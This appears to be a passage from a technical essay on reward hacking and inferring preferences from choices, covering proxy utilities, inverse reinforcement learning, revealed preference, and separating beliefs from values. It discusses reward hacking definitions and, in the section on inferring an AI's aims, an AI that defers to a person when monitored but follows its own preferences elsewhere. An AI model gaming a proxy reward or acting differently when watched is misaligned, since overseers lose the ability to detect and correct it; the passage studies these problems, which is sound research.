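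The objection is right that any finite collection of decisions has a positive threshold. For any collection, finite or infinite, the threshold is the greatest lower bound of the ratio of lost U to gained V, taken over the pairs of options in which V favours the one the principal likes less. The threshold therefore depends on how close the agent's decisions come to the principal's point of indifference while V still favours the wrong option.

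Infinitely many lotteries can leave a wide margin. Suppose the agent chooses only among c for certain and lotteries that mix a and b in any proportions. Both U and V rise with the probability of b, so the principal and the agent rank these lotteries the same way. They also both rank c above all of them as long as ε is below 0.5. Skalse and colleagues use a similar set, with one fixed policy and all mixtures of two others, to show that unhackable rewards can exist even with infinitely many policies. By contrast, choices between b and mixtures of a and c leave no margin.

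Real probabilities, such as the chance of rain or of a delayed train, don't come in hundredths, so an agent that makes many decisions will probably face some close calls. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between b and a lottery that gives c with probability q, where q is random and uniform between 0 and 1. At a weight of 0.01, the agent and the principal disagree on one decision in a hundred. After 69 decisions, there is an even chance that they have disagreed at least once. The weight would have to be about 0.0007 for an even chance of no disagreement in a thousand decisions.

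The loss is small if the decisions are random. When the agent and principal disagree, the principal loses 0.005 on average, so the average loss per decision is ε²/2, or 0.00005. Over a thousand decisions, this adds up to about 0.05. But someone who knows both utilities, and gains when the principal loses, could pick decisions with q just below 0.51 every time. With the same weight, the principal would then lose nearly 0.01 per decision, or nearly 10 in total.

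Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring pairs whose true rewards differ by less than some tolerance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formalises a similar idea, counting a disagreement only if each side's preference exceeds the tolerance. According to the paper, small, rare disagreements are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns.

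With this second kind of tolerance, a small enough weight keeps every choice between lotteries within tolerance. If the principal prefers p to q and the agent prefers q to p, the sizes of their two preferences add up to ε(V(q) − V(p)). This is at most ε times the range of V, so the smaller preference is at most half of that. In the example, the limit is 0.005, and the choice between b and the 0.505 lottery reaches it because each side prefers its own option by 0.005. The impossibility result therefore concerns exact agreement and does not imply that a small weight can cause a large loss in any one choice.

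The tolerance needed can nevertheless be large when an agent acts over many steps. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mainly studies agents that have the right reward but a slightly wrong model of what their actions lead to. The paper proves that such errors also cause strictly opposite rankings on the sets covered by the first theorem, and calculates a tolerance that is always sufficient. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and that, for every state and action, the model misplaces at most 0.001 of the probability. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward can be at most 10, and a tolerance of about 0.09 is enough. At 0.99, the maximum total is ten times larger, at 100, but the sufficient tolerance is about a hundred times larger, at 9.

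Another response to the objection is to count only the comparisons that are likely to arise. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is unlikely to discover a complex behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, so such behaviour is little cause for concern. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies their definition to the successive policies of a system trained with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects its answers. Hacking here means that acceptance rises while correctness falls. Suppose that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and that acceptance rises from 50 to 80 per cent and correctness from 45 to 60 per cent. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10 to 25 per cent, but this isn't hacking under this definition, because correctness also rises.

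In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan want a definition that distinguishes reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one. They start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, and call it hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Like containment, it depends on the proxy's optimal policy, but it compares that policy with a reference policy rather than with the best one.

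The three-state example from the previous section fails even this more lenient test. If the reference policy stays or moves with equal probability, the true reward and the M/20 proxy have a correlation of about 0.996 over the states it visits. Yet the agent that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1, against 0.48 for the reference policy.

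## What a finite record of choices can and cannot reveal

So far we have taken both utilities as given. In practice, an agent or its designer often has to infer the principal's utility from the principal's past choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. The containment results limit this inference because, if a slightly different utility leads to the same choices, we cannot tell from those choices which of the two utilities the principal has.

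### The cone of utilities that fit

Suppose the record contains n choices. In the i-th, the principal took option pᵢ and rejected option qᵢ, and each preference was strict, so U(pᵢ) > U(qᵢ). A choice from a longer list counts as one pair for every rejected option. Let g be the smallest of these differences in U, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. For every pair,

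W(pᵢ) − W(qᵢ) = U(pᵢ) − U(qᵢ) + ε(V(pᵢ) − V(qᵢ)) ≥ g − εR.

If ε is below g/R, the right-hand side is positive, so U + εV fits the record exactly as well as U does. This holds for every bounded V, including one the principal would find repugnant.

The exact limit on ε is the previous section's threshold for pairs, with the minimum taken only over the pairs in the record. A finite record always leaves some margin for ε, whereas the lottery theorem left none because the ratios among all possible lotteries can come arbitrarily close to zero.

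Geometrically, a utility over m outcomes is a point in m-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each outcome. Each strict choice excludes the half of the space in which the rejected option does at least as well as the chosen one. The remaining utilities form a cone, because multiplying one by a positive number or adding two together gives another utility that fits the choices. The true utility U lies strictly inside this cone. The threshold weight is how far we can move from U in the direction of V, measured in multiples of V, before we reach the cone's boundary.

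### Narrowing the cone by halving

Well-chosen questions narrow the cone quickly. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and set the utilities of these cities to 1 and 0. Bangkok's utility is 0.7, but the observer knows only that it is between 0 and 1. The observer offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability q and Amsterdam otherwise. The lottery has expected utility q, so the traveller's choice shows whether Bangkok's utility is more or less than q. The observer then sets q to the midpoint of the remaining interval and asks again.

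| Question | q | Traveller takes | Bangkok's utility lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Bangkok | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | the lottery | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Bangkok | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | Bangkok | 0.6875 and 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.7002 | the lottery | 0.6992 and 0.7002 |

Every answer halves the interval, so its width is 2^−k after k answers, or 1/1024 after ten. Even then, a V that is 1 for Bangkok and 0 for the other cities fits the record at any weight below about 0.0002.

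Halving is fast because it asks about lotteries close to the point of indifference. If q were random and uniform between 0 and 1, ten questions would leave an interval about 0.18 wide on average, and narrowing it to 1/1024 would take about 2,000 questions. But halving is vulnerable to mistakes. If the traveller answered the first question wrongly, the observer would look only between 0 and 0.5. Every later answer would favour Bangkok, and the estimate would settle just below 0.5.

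### Outcomes that never appeared

Suppose the observer asks ten such questions about every outcome between the best and the worst, and takes the midpoint of each final interval as the estimate. Each estimate is then off by at most 1/2048, and so is the expected utility of any lottery over these outcomes. Containment may still fail, but an agent that maximises the estimated utility will choose a lottery whose expected utility for the principal is at most 1/1024 below the best available. This bound also applies to choices between lotteries the principal has never seen.

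No such limit applies to outcomes missing from the record. Suppose none of the questions mentioned Tokyo, and let V be 1 for Tokyo and 0 for every other city. V is zero for every option in the record, so U + εV fits the record at any weight ε, positive or negative. An agent might infer that Tokyo is worth 50 when its true value to the traveller is −50. It would book Tokyo instead of Cardiff, and the traveller would lose 51. Further questions about Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam cannot reduce this error.

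An observer can estimate Tokyo's utility from the recorded choices by assuming that utility depends on features the cities share, such as climate and price. The estimate is only as good as that assumption.

### Kosoy's argument and Christiano's objections

Vanessa Kosoy relied on the narrowing of the cone in an online discussion with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, about how to construct a utility function that people would be happy to see an AI system maximise. Her argument has five steps:

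1. A person plays a game with many possible moves and chooses an optimal policy. Let M be the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the person's available policies can produce.
2. The utilities that make the observed policy optimal in M form a cone.
3. An inference procedure picks a utility well inside the cone, for instance near its centre.
4. If the outcomes and the person's utility stay the same, the cone generically narrows as the game becomes more complex. In a sufficiently complex game, the inferred utility is therefore close to the true one.
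5. A superintelligent system maximises the inferred utility over a larger set N, which contains M and whatever other mixtures of outcomes the system can bring about.

The polygons from earlier illustrate the fourth step. Someone who picks a corner of the hexagon reveals the direction of their utility only to within 30 degrees. With 100 sides the margin is 1.8 degrees, and on the disc the choice reveals the direction exactly. Choices from richer sets are more informative because a smaller change in the direction of utility changes the best choice, which is also why containment is fragile in those sets.

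But a richer game does not always narrow the cone. If the traveller can choose any lottery over the three cities, they will choose the one that guarantees Cardiff, which does not reveal how Bangkok compares with Amsterdam. An informative game has to force trade-offs, for example by starting with a random draw that decides which of the ten halving questions the traveller must answer. A complete policy for this game includes answers to all ten.

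The fifth step is safe if N contains only new lotteries over outcomes that the person already compared in the game. Kosoy held the list of outcomes fixed, but the person's choice doesn't constrain the utility of a listed outcome that no policy in M can produce. A system that can produce such an outcome faces the Tokyo problem, however narrow the cone is in other directions.

Christiano agreed that suitable utility functions exist and that observing people is the way to find one, but he had doubts about the inference. He asked what the procedure would do with a committee. Kosoy answered that if the members choose an efficient policy, one that can't be changed to benefit some members without harming others, it maximises some weighted average of their utilities. The procedure would then infer approximately such an average. Christiano replied that almost no real committee has reached an efficient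 compromise, and that assuming it has "is dodging the difficulty". He did not see how to recover the right compromise from the committee's actual decisions, except by working out how its members would reflect and then running that process.

This objection also applies to one person who reasons imperfectly, and narrowing the cone does not resolve it. If the observed policy is not optimal, the person's true utility lies outside the cone, and more data of the same kind may only make the wrong answer more precise. Kosoy proposed modeling imperfect reasoning as limited computing power combined with certain prior assumptions, so that choices made after long deliberation would count most. She acknowledged that inferring the assumptions and the utility together could cause overfitting, a problem related to the confounding of belief and value.

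Christiano also doubted that the method would be practical. Kosoy wanted to train the inference procedure on artificial agents with known utilities and then apply it to people. Christiano thought this required strong assumptions about how well the training would carry over. He added that a system may predict a utility as well as any efficient method can and still be too inaccurate to train another system to maximise it. Kosoy accepted this last point. Christiano considered the approach "at best plan B", to be used if nothing with more direct feedback worked.

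### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour in a Markov decision process. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an exact condition for a reward to fit an observed policy, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, γ the discount factor, P_π the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy π, and P_a the table when the agent always takes action a. The values of the states under π satisfy v = R + γP_π v, so v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

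(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

A reward R fits the observed choices if each observed action leads to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those from any other action. These inequalities are linear in R, so the rewards that fit form a cone. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

The three-state example shows how wide the cone can be. Suppose we see the principal always move, and we know that the reward is 0 at the common state and 100 at the terminal goal. With a success probability of 0.01, always moving is optimal for any reward at the instrumental goal from −100 to 0.99. The true reward there is −1, but an agent that infers 0.5 behaves exactly as the principal does.

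If the success probability falls to 0.001, the principal would still always move. But for the agent, always moving is worth only 0.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal is worth 0.5, so it stays there and the principal gets −1 per step. The inferred reward, which was harmless in the environment where the agent learned it, leads to the worst policy in this one.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward. The first, representational unidentifiability, has two sources. Rewards can be expressed in different units, since a positive affine transformation of them changes no behaviour in any environment, and constant rewards fit all behaviour. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises because one environment did not test the agent enough. In one of their mazes, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or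 another square y on the way may have a smaller reward. A second maze, with different walls, can reveal that y is rewarding too, and a third shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11.

Amin and Singh prove that a small number of experiments is enough if the observer can choose any transition probabilities. Their method first finds the best and the worst state by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay in its current state forever or switch to the other member of the pair. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates. The method then estimates where each remaining state falls between the best and the worst. In each of these states, the agent can stay put or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst, and its choice halves the range of possible values. Each experiment yields an entire policy, with a choice for every state, so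 the method can do this for all the remaining states at once. For 1,024 states and a precision of 1/1024, it takes about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst and ten to estimate the rest.

Amin and Singh consider such control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only choose from a given set of environments. They propose always picking the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of possible rewards. Their simulations use 10 × 10 mazes in which one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. Even the best single-maze method was off by more than 5 on at least one square's reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, to generalise to new ones. It points out that letting a person actively help the machine in a single environment does not solve the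 identification problem.

### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what would remain unknown even with unlimited data from one environment. The table gives some of its results. Potential-based shaping, described earlier, adds rewards that cancel out along any path.

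| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All optimal policies | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A noisy policy, in which costlier mistakes are rarer | Shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the expected reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noise-free comparisons of stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are zero |
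| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | The scale, shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards the agent can never reach |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noise-free ones. In the noisy model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference in value. In the model's simplest form, someone who picks the better option 73 per cent of the time values it 1 unit more than the other. Without noise, the person always picks the better option, so the choices show only the order. Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise.

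They also point out that a unique answer is often unnecessary. Most of these sources are sufficient to compute an optimal policy for the environment that supplied the data. Noise-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking of sure outcomes does not determine how lotteries over those outcomes are ranked.

A learned reward that fits the data from one environment can be wrong in another. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal chances, and the true reward is 1 in either case. A learned reward of −98 for sun and 100 for rain also averages 1, so it fits any data that depend only on the expected reward. If the chance of sun rises to 0.6, the action is still worth 1 to the principal, but its expected learned reward is −18.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that in such cases the learned reward can take any value wherever the transition probabilities have changed. The proof requires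 rewards that may depend on the next state.

Changing the environment causes a similar problem when the observer doesn't know a person's attitude to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) suppose that the observer knows the total reward of each history but not the utility the person assigns to it. They prove that two utilities can make the same policy optimal in one environment but have no optimal policy in common in another that differs only in its transition probabilities. The problem can also arise within a single environment. In one of their examples, two utilities make the observed policy optimal, but another policy that is optimal under the first utility loses at least 1 under the second. Finding a utility that makes the observed policy optimal therefore does not guarantee containment, which concerns every policy that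 is optimal under the inferred utility.

The optimal policies for all possible transition probabilities and rewards uniquely determine the utility if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps, but no finite record of choices contains that much information.

All these results assume that the observer has the right model of how people choose. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory what they would do in a small decision problem with monetary rewards. Ten gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, which the usual models of inverse reinforcement learning do not allow.

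### Recovering preferences as the data grow

Economists have studied when a growing record of choices eventually reveals an agent's preferences in full. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers Bob one pair of options after another. She sees which option he takes, but not whether he would have been just as happy with the other. Without further assumptions, Alice can learn nothing, because Bob could have made any series of choices if he were indifferent between all the options.

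Their main conditions on Bob's preferences are these:

- Completeness: of any two options, he finds at least one at least as good as the other.
- Continuity: if he does not find x at least as good as y, the same is true of all options sufficiently close to x and y.
- Local strictness: whenever he finds x at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and to y such that he strictly prefers the first to the second.

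Local strictness excludes complete indifference, and continuity lets Alice infer Bob's preferences about options near those she has asked about. Together with some technical conditions, these assumptions ensure that any sequence of preferences that fits the growing record converges to Bob's, even if his are not transitive.

Bob may also make mistakes. In a second model, Chambers and colleagues assume that the pairs are random and that, for each pair, Bob has a probability above one half of choosing the option he prefers. Alice picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest recorded choices. Her estimate still converges to his true preference, even though she does not know how often he errs. This method is more robust than simple halving, where one wrong answer misdirects every later question.

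Recovering a utility is harder than recovering a preference. The utilities U, U/2, U/3 and so on all represent the same preferences, but they converge to a utility of zero everywhere, which represents complete indifference. Fixing the utilities of two outcomes rules out this example, but Chambers, Echenique and Lambert warn in *Recovering utility* (2023) that even when the utility representation is unique, a sequence of utilities can fit larger and larger records and still converge to something other than the true utility.

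The problem disappears if the options are sums of money that depend on the state of the world, and the person prefers more money in every state to less. Money helps because everyone agrees in advance that more is better. In many standard models of choice under uncertainty, any experiment with such options that recovers the person's preference also recovers their utility.

These theorems describe a limit, and after any finite number of strict choices the cone still has some width. Continuity also helps only with options close to one in the record. A lottery with a slightly different chance of Cardiff is close to one the traveller has already judged, but a trip to Tokyo may not be close to anything in the record.

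### Inferring an AI's aims from its choices

The same methods can be applied to the agent. In *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, Suleymanov (2026) considers an AI that repeatedly chooses from menus of options on a person's behalf. The person follows a Luce rule, which means choosing each option with a probability proportional to its utility. If x, y and z have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the person picks them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With probability α, the AI follows the person's rule. Otherwise it follows a Luce rule based on its own utility v:

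P(x from S) = α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv,

where u is the person's utility and the sums run over the menu S. Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance and the similarity of u and v its alignment. This model mixes two ways of choosing, whereas U + εV mixes two utilities before the agent maximises. It therefore has no threshold weight: if u and v differ in more than scale, the AI's own utility affects its choice probabilities whenever α is below 1.

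In the laboratory setting, an analyst observes both the person's choices and the AI's. The important clue is the ratio between the probabilities of two options, which a single Luce rule keeps the same on every menu but a mixture of two different rules generally does not. In Suleymanov's example, the person has the utilities above, and the AI picks x, y and z a third of the time each. When z is missing, the AI picks x with probability 7/15 and y with probability 8/15, so the ratio of x to y changes from 1 to 7/8.

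To find α, the analyst calculates how much the ratio changes. Let S be the full menu and T the menu without z, and write A for the AI's probabilities and H for the person's:

- A(x, S)A(y, T) − A(y, S)A(x, T) = 1/45.
- The same expression with A from S and H from T, plus the same expression with H from S and A from T, equals 2/45.

Substituting the model into both shows that the first equals α(1 − α)K and the second (1 − α)K, with the same K, so their ratio is α, which is 1/2 here. The analyst can then subtract the person's share from the AI's choices. For x on the full menu, this gives (1/3 − 1/2 · 1/2)/(1/2) = 1/6, and the results for y and z are 1/3 and 1/2. The AI's own utilities are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3, the reverse of the person's ranking, although the AI seemed indifferent when choosing from the full menu.

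Whenever the AI's choice probabilities differ from the person's, the laboratory data determine α, and determine u and v up to scale. If the probabilities are identical, the analyst cannot tell whether the AI shares the person's preferences or has different ones and always defers. Suleymanov notes that the distinction matters because a small drop in compliance later could do great harm if the AI's own preferences are very different from the person's.

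In the field setting, the analyst sees only the AI's choices. Swapping u with v and α with 1 − α leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so no amount of data can show which utility is the person's. Apart from this ambiguity, the choices identify the two utilities and their weights, except in rare special cases, if there are at least four options and the choices violate the constant-ratio property. In an example with four options, the analyst learns that one utility has a weight of 3/4 and the other 1/4, and that they rank the options in opposite orders. An analyst who assumes that the AI mostly defers to the person can then tell which utility is the person's. If the choices satisfy the constant-ratio property, they don't show whether the AI is perfectly aligned, fully compliant or entirely autonomous.

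Suleymanov suggests comparing the compliance recovered in the two settings, because an AI might defer to the person when monitored in a laboratory but follow its own preferences elsewhere.

The identification results assume that the analyst knows the choice probabilities exactly. In the laboratory example, the AI chooses x from the smaller menu with probability 0.467, compared with the 0.5 that constant ratios would imply. Even if the probabilities for the full menu are known, the analyst needs about 900 choices from the smaller menu for this difference to reach two standard errors.

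Small misalignments are much harder to detect in this way. According to Suleymanov's formulas, K is proportional to the product of two factors, each of which shrinks in proportion to the difference between u and v. If that difference becomes ten times smaller, the change in the ratio becomes about a hundred times smaller, and the analyst needs about 10,000 times as many choices to see it. Comparing the AI's choices directly with the person's requires only about a hundred times as many. That comparison can show that the AI's choices differ from the person's, but a slight difference could come from an AI with almost the same preferences or from one with very different preferences that almost always defers.

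## Uncertainty: choices mix what the principal believes with what it values

In the earlier examples, an observer knew the chance that a lottery would yield Cardiff. In most real decisions, nobody states the probabilities, and the principal relies on its own beliefs about things such as whether it will rain. The observer then has to infer both beliefs and values from the same choices, and many combinations fit those choices equally well.

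### Only the products show

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) examines a case that Robert Aumann put to Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of choice under uncertainty, in private letters. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he is a surgeon and she wants his expert estimate of her chances, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome. His bets may not reveal that estimate, because money would mean less to him if she died.

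Let p(s) be the probability he gives to state s, and k(s) the utility of a dollar to him in that state. A bet that pays x(s) dollars in state s has expected utility

Σ p(s)k(s)x(s).

His choices therefore depend only on the products p(s)k(s), and two different pairs of beliefs and utilities can have the same products:

| | Operation succeeds | Operation fails |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
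| First pair: utility of a dollar | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second pair: probability | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second pair: utility of a dollar | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Product, for both pairs | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Under either pair of beliefs and values, Mr Smith would rather have $100 if the operation succeeds than any sum below $200 if it fails, and the two pairs lead to the same choice on every other bet. If the first pair is correct, an observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to Mr Smith will wrongly conclude that he thinks success is twice as likely as failure.

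The same holds for any number of states. If we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, no choice changes. In the extreme case, Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He would then refuse to pay a cent for a bet on failure, just as if he thought failure impossible.

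Savage's theory arrives at a single set of probabilities by using a utility that is the same in every state. Baccelli points out that Savage's axioms do not justify this choice, because Mr Smith's preferences in the table satisfy all of them. Savage replied to Aumann that the outcomes should be described more fully, for example as "$50 and the operation has failed". But his method would then require preferences about impossible options, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails.

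The ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent uses the principal's own probabilities, whichever pair it infers, but it matters when the agent has better information. Suppose an agent manages Mr Smith's money, has good evidence that the operation will fail with probability 0.6, and can secure him $100 in one state or the other. With the first pair's utilities, the money is worth 0.4 · 100 = 40 if he gets it after a success and 0.6 · 50 = 30 if he gets it after a failure. With the second pair's utilities, the figures are 30 and 45. The agent would therefore secure the money for a success if it inferred the first pair and for a failure if it inferred the second, even though both pairs fit the same record of choices.

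### A rare state can hide a large error

Suppose a proxy utility is correct in every state except one, r, where it misjudges option x by v(x). By the principal's beliefs, the proxy's expected value for x is

U(x) + p(r)v(x),

so the probability of r plays the part of the weight ε. If the principal thinks r has probability 0.001, an error confined to r has a weight of 0.001.

For example, a household robot chooses between fresh and recirculated air, and the householder thinks the probability of a gas leak is 0.001. The proxy overvalues recirculated air during a leak by 50 units.

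| | Fresh air | Recirculated air |
|---|---|---|
| True utility without a leak | 10 | 9 |
| True utility during a leak | 0 | −30 |
| Proxy utility during a leak | 0 | 20 |
| True expected utility | 9.99 | 8.96 |
| Proxy's expected utility | 9.99 | 9.01 |

The error of 50 adds only 0.05 to the expected value of recirculated air. The options differ by about 1, so the robot still chooses fresh air, as the householder would. A record of similar choices would not reveal the error, because the proxy lies inside the cone of utilities that fit the record.

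Suppose the robot learns from a sensor that there is a leak. It compares 0 with 20 and recirculates the air, which leaves the householder 30 worse off. The robot does not need to be certain of the leak to do this. If it thinks a leak has probability q, fresh air scores (1 − q) − 20q = 1 − 21q higher on the proxy than recirculated air, so the robot switches to recirculated air once q exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

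This doesn't contradict the general bound on regret. The householder puts the probability of a leak at 0.001, so by that estimate recirculating the air during leaks has an expected loss of 0.001 · 30 = 0.03, which is below 0.05. But if the probability is really 0.1, the expected loss is 3.

Containment fails for these policies no matter how rare leaks are. A policy that recirculates the air only during a leak loses 30p(r) in U and gains 50p(r) from the error, so the gain exceeds the loss at any nonzero p(r). A low probability of a leak protects the principal only while the agent cannot tell whether one has occurred.

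### Whose beliefs should the agent use?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, questions whether an agent should separate beliefs from values at all. His argument in *Policy Alignment*, a forum post from 2018, has four premises:

1. Even a perfectly rational person's choices do not determine their beliefs and their utility separately.
2. What a person wants from a helper is that it does what they prefer it to do.
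3. A rational person ranks the helper's possible actions by expected utility, calculated with the person's own beliefs.
4. This ranking depends only on the combination of beliefs and utility, so the helper need not separate them.

Demski concludes that the helper should try to take the action with the highest expected utility according to the person's beliefs. He calls this policy alignment and contrasts it with value learning, where an AI learns the person's utility function but maximises it using its own beliefs.

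The first premise rests on what Demski calls the Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. In Jeffrey's decision theory, actions are events like any others, and a person ranks events by how good things are on average if the event happens. Scale the utilities so that their overall average is zero. Then choose a small number c, and replace each outcome's probability p and utility u with

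p(1 + cu) and u/(1 + cu).

Each outcome's probability times its utility, pu, stays the same. If an event had average utility m, its new average is m/(1 + cm), which rises with m, so the ranking of events does not change. With c = 1/2, three equally likely outcomes with utilities −1, 0 and 1 become outcomes with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 and utilities −2, 0 and 2/3. Demski gives the example of an agent that wants to maximise love and ignores evidence that love isn't real. It may think a world without love is almost impossible, or it may not care what happens in such a world. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this ambiguity only because it takes the probabilities as given.

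Demski gives three examples in which value learning and policy alignment lead to different actions. In the simplest, the person and the AI disagree about whether a plan will work and have no time to settle it. Suppose the plan is worth 100 to the person if it works and −200 if it fails. The AI thinks it will work with probability 0.9, and the person thinks 0.1. The plan's expected utility is then 70 by the AI's beliefs and −170 by the person's, so a value learner carries it out and a policy-aligned AI does not.

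Another example involves Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices reliably. Depending on an obscure digit of pi, Omega either asks for a small payment or gives a large reward, but it rewards only those it predicts would have paid. On Demski's view, a person who doesn't know the digit wants the AI to be willing to pay. An AI that had the digit in memory from the start refuses, because it already knows that the digit rules out the reward. In the third example, an AI whose initial beliefs contain no information about our world might agree to serve alien values here in return for favours in some other possible world that it considers more probable.

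Commenters objected that a better-informed agent should use what it knows. One argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket even if the person, who doesn't know them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that the person will want the AI to buy tickets in such cases if they trust its beliefs about lotteries, and otherwise has no reason to want it to. More generally, the AI may use any forecasting method that the person trusts more than their own judgement. The commenter still objected that an AI that is right but has no chance to explain itself would leave the winning ticket unbought. If the AI can change the person's beliefs by explaining its plans, the commenter added, it is aligned with something it can manipulate.

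Another commenter preferred a compromise, in which the AI maximises the person's utility using its own beliefs but asks for clarification when the resulting choice is too far from one the person would approve. Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought that whose beliefs the AI should use depended on what probabilities are. If they are objective, the AI should use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones, but if they express how much a person cares about each possible world, it may be right to use the person's.

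Demski's proposal is more cautious when the AI's confidence is misplaced, but it wastes the AI's knowledge when the AI is right and the person doesn't trust it. Neither approach corrects the error about the gas leak. The householder would want the robot to respond to its sensor, so a policy-aligned robot would do so. It would then need to know which kind of air the householder prefers during a leak. The true difference between the products for that state is 0.03, smaller than the error of 0.05.

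### Asking about each state

Asking the householder directly which kind of air they would want during a leak removes the factor of 0.001. The answer is fresh air, which contradicts the proxy. Choices between lotteries that all take place during a leak would reveal the utilities in that state more precisely.

Such answers determine the utility within each state up to a positive affine transformation, which may differ from state to state. Mr Smith prefers more money to less after a failed operation whether a dollar is then worth 1 to him or 1/2. An agent needs to know which only if it must act without knowing the state. To choose the air when a leak has a probability of 5 per cent, the robot must know that the stakes are thirty times as high during a leak (30 units rather than 1), and it can't learn this from separate answers about the two states.

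Economists have tried to find the missing scale by asking people to rank hypothetical options. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, derived probabilities and utilities together without assuming any relation between preferences in different states. Baccelli explains how a method of theirs would work for Mr Smith:

- His choices between real bets reveal the products, 1/2 for success and 1/4 for failure.
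- He then ranks lotteries whose outcomes include the state, such as an even chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$20 and the operation has failed". These lotteries come with stated probabilities, so his own beliefs don't matter, and his answers show that a dollar is worth half as much to him after a failure.
- Dividing the products by 1 and 1/2 gives 1/2 and 1/2, his true probabilities.

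Karni and Schmeidler's method requires the two sets of preferences to agree within each state. A related theory by Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, uses preferences under one hypothetical probability distribution over the states. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the choice of that distribution is arbitrary, so this theory does not guarantee a unique answer, whereas Karni and Schmeidler's method does.

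Baccelli mainly objects that some of these comparisons are not choices anyone could make. Mr Smith acts on the beliefs he has, and cannot choose between betting with one set of beliefs and betting with another. The observer has to rely on what he says he would prefer. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in some similar way.

The economist Jacques Drèze, who worked on the problem from his 1958 doctoral thesis onwards, looked for solutions that use only real choices. He mentions the common view that medical decisions should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities, which requires separating the two. He proposes observing how a person's choices change when the probabilities change, either because the person acts to change them or because new information arrives. In his example, a sailor planning to cross the Atlantic can take on a crew,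 which lowers the risk of losing the mast in a storm, or wait for the next day's forecast.

A simplified calculation shows how a forecast helps. Suppose there are two possible forecasts, A and B, which the sailor knows to be equally likely. Before hearing the forecast, he chooses between bets that pay only if a particular forecast and a particular kind of weather both occur. These choices reveal the four products, up to a common scale:

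| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Forecast B | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Let a dollar be worth k in a storm and m otherwise. Dividing the products by k and m must give probabilities with the same total for each forecast, so

0.4/k + 0.8/m = 1.2/k + 0.4/m,

which gives k = 2m. A dollar is worth twice as much to the sailor in a storm, and he thinks a storm has probability 0.2 after forecast A and 0.6 after forecast B.

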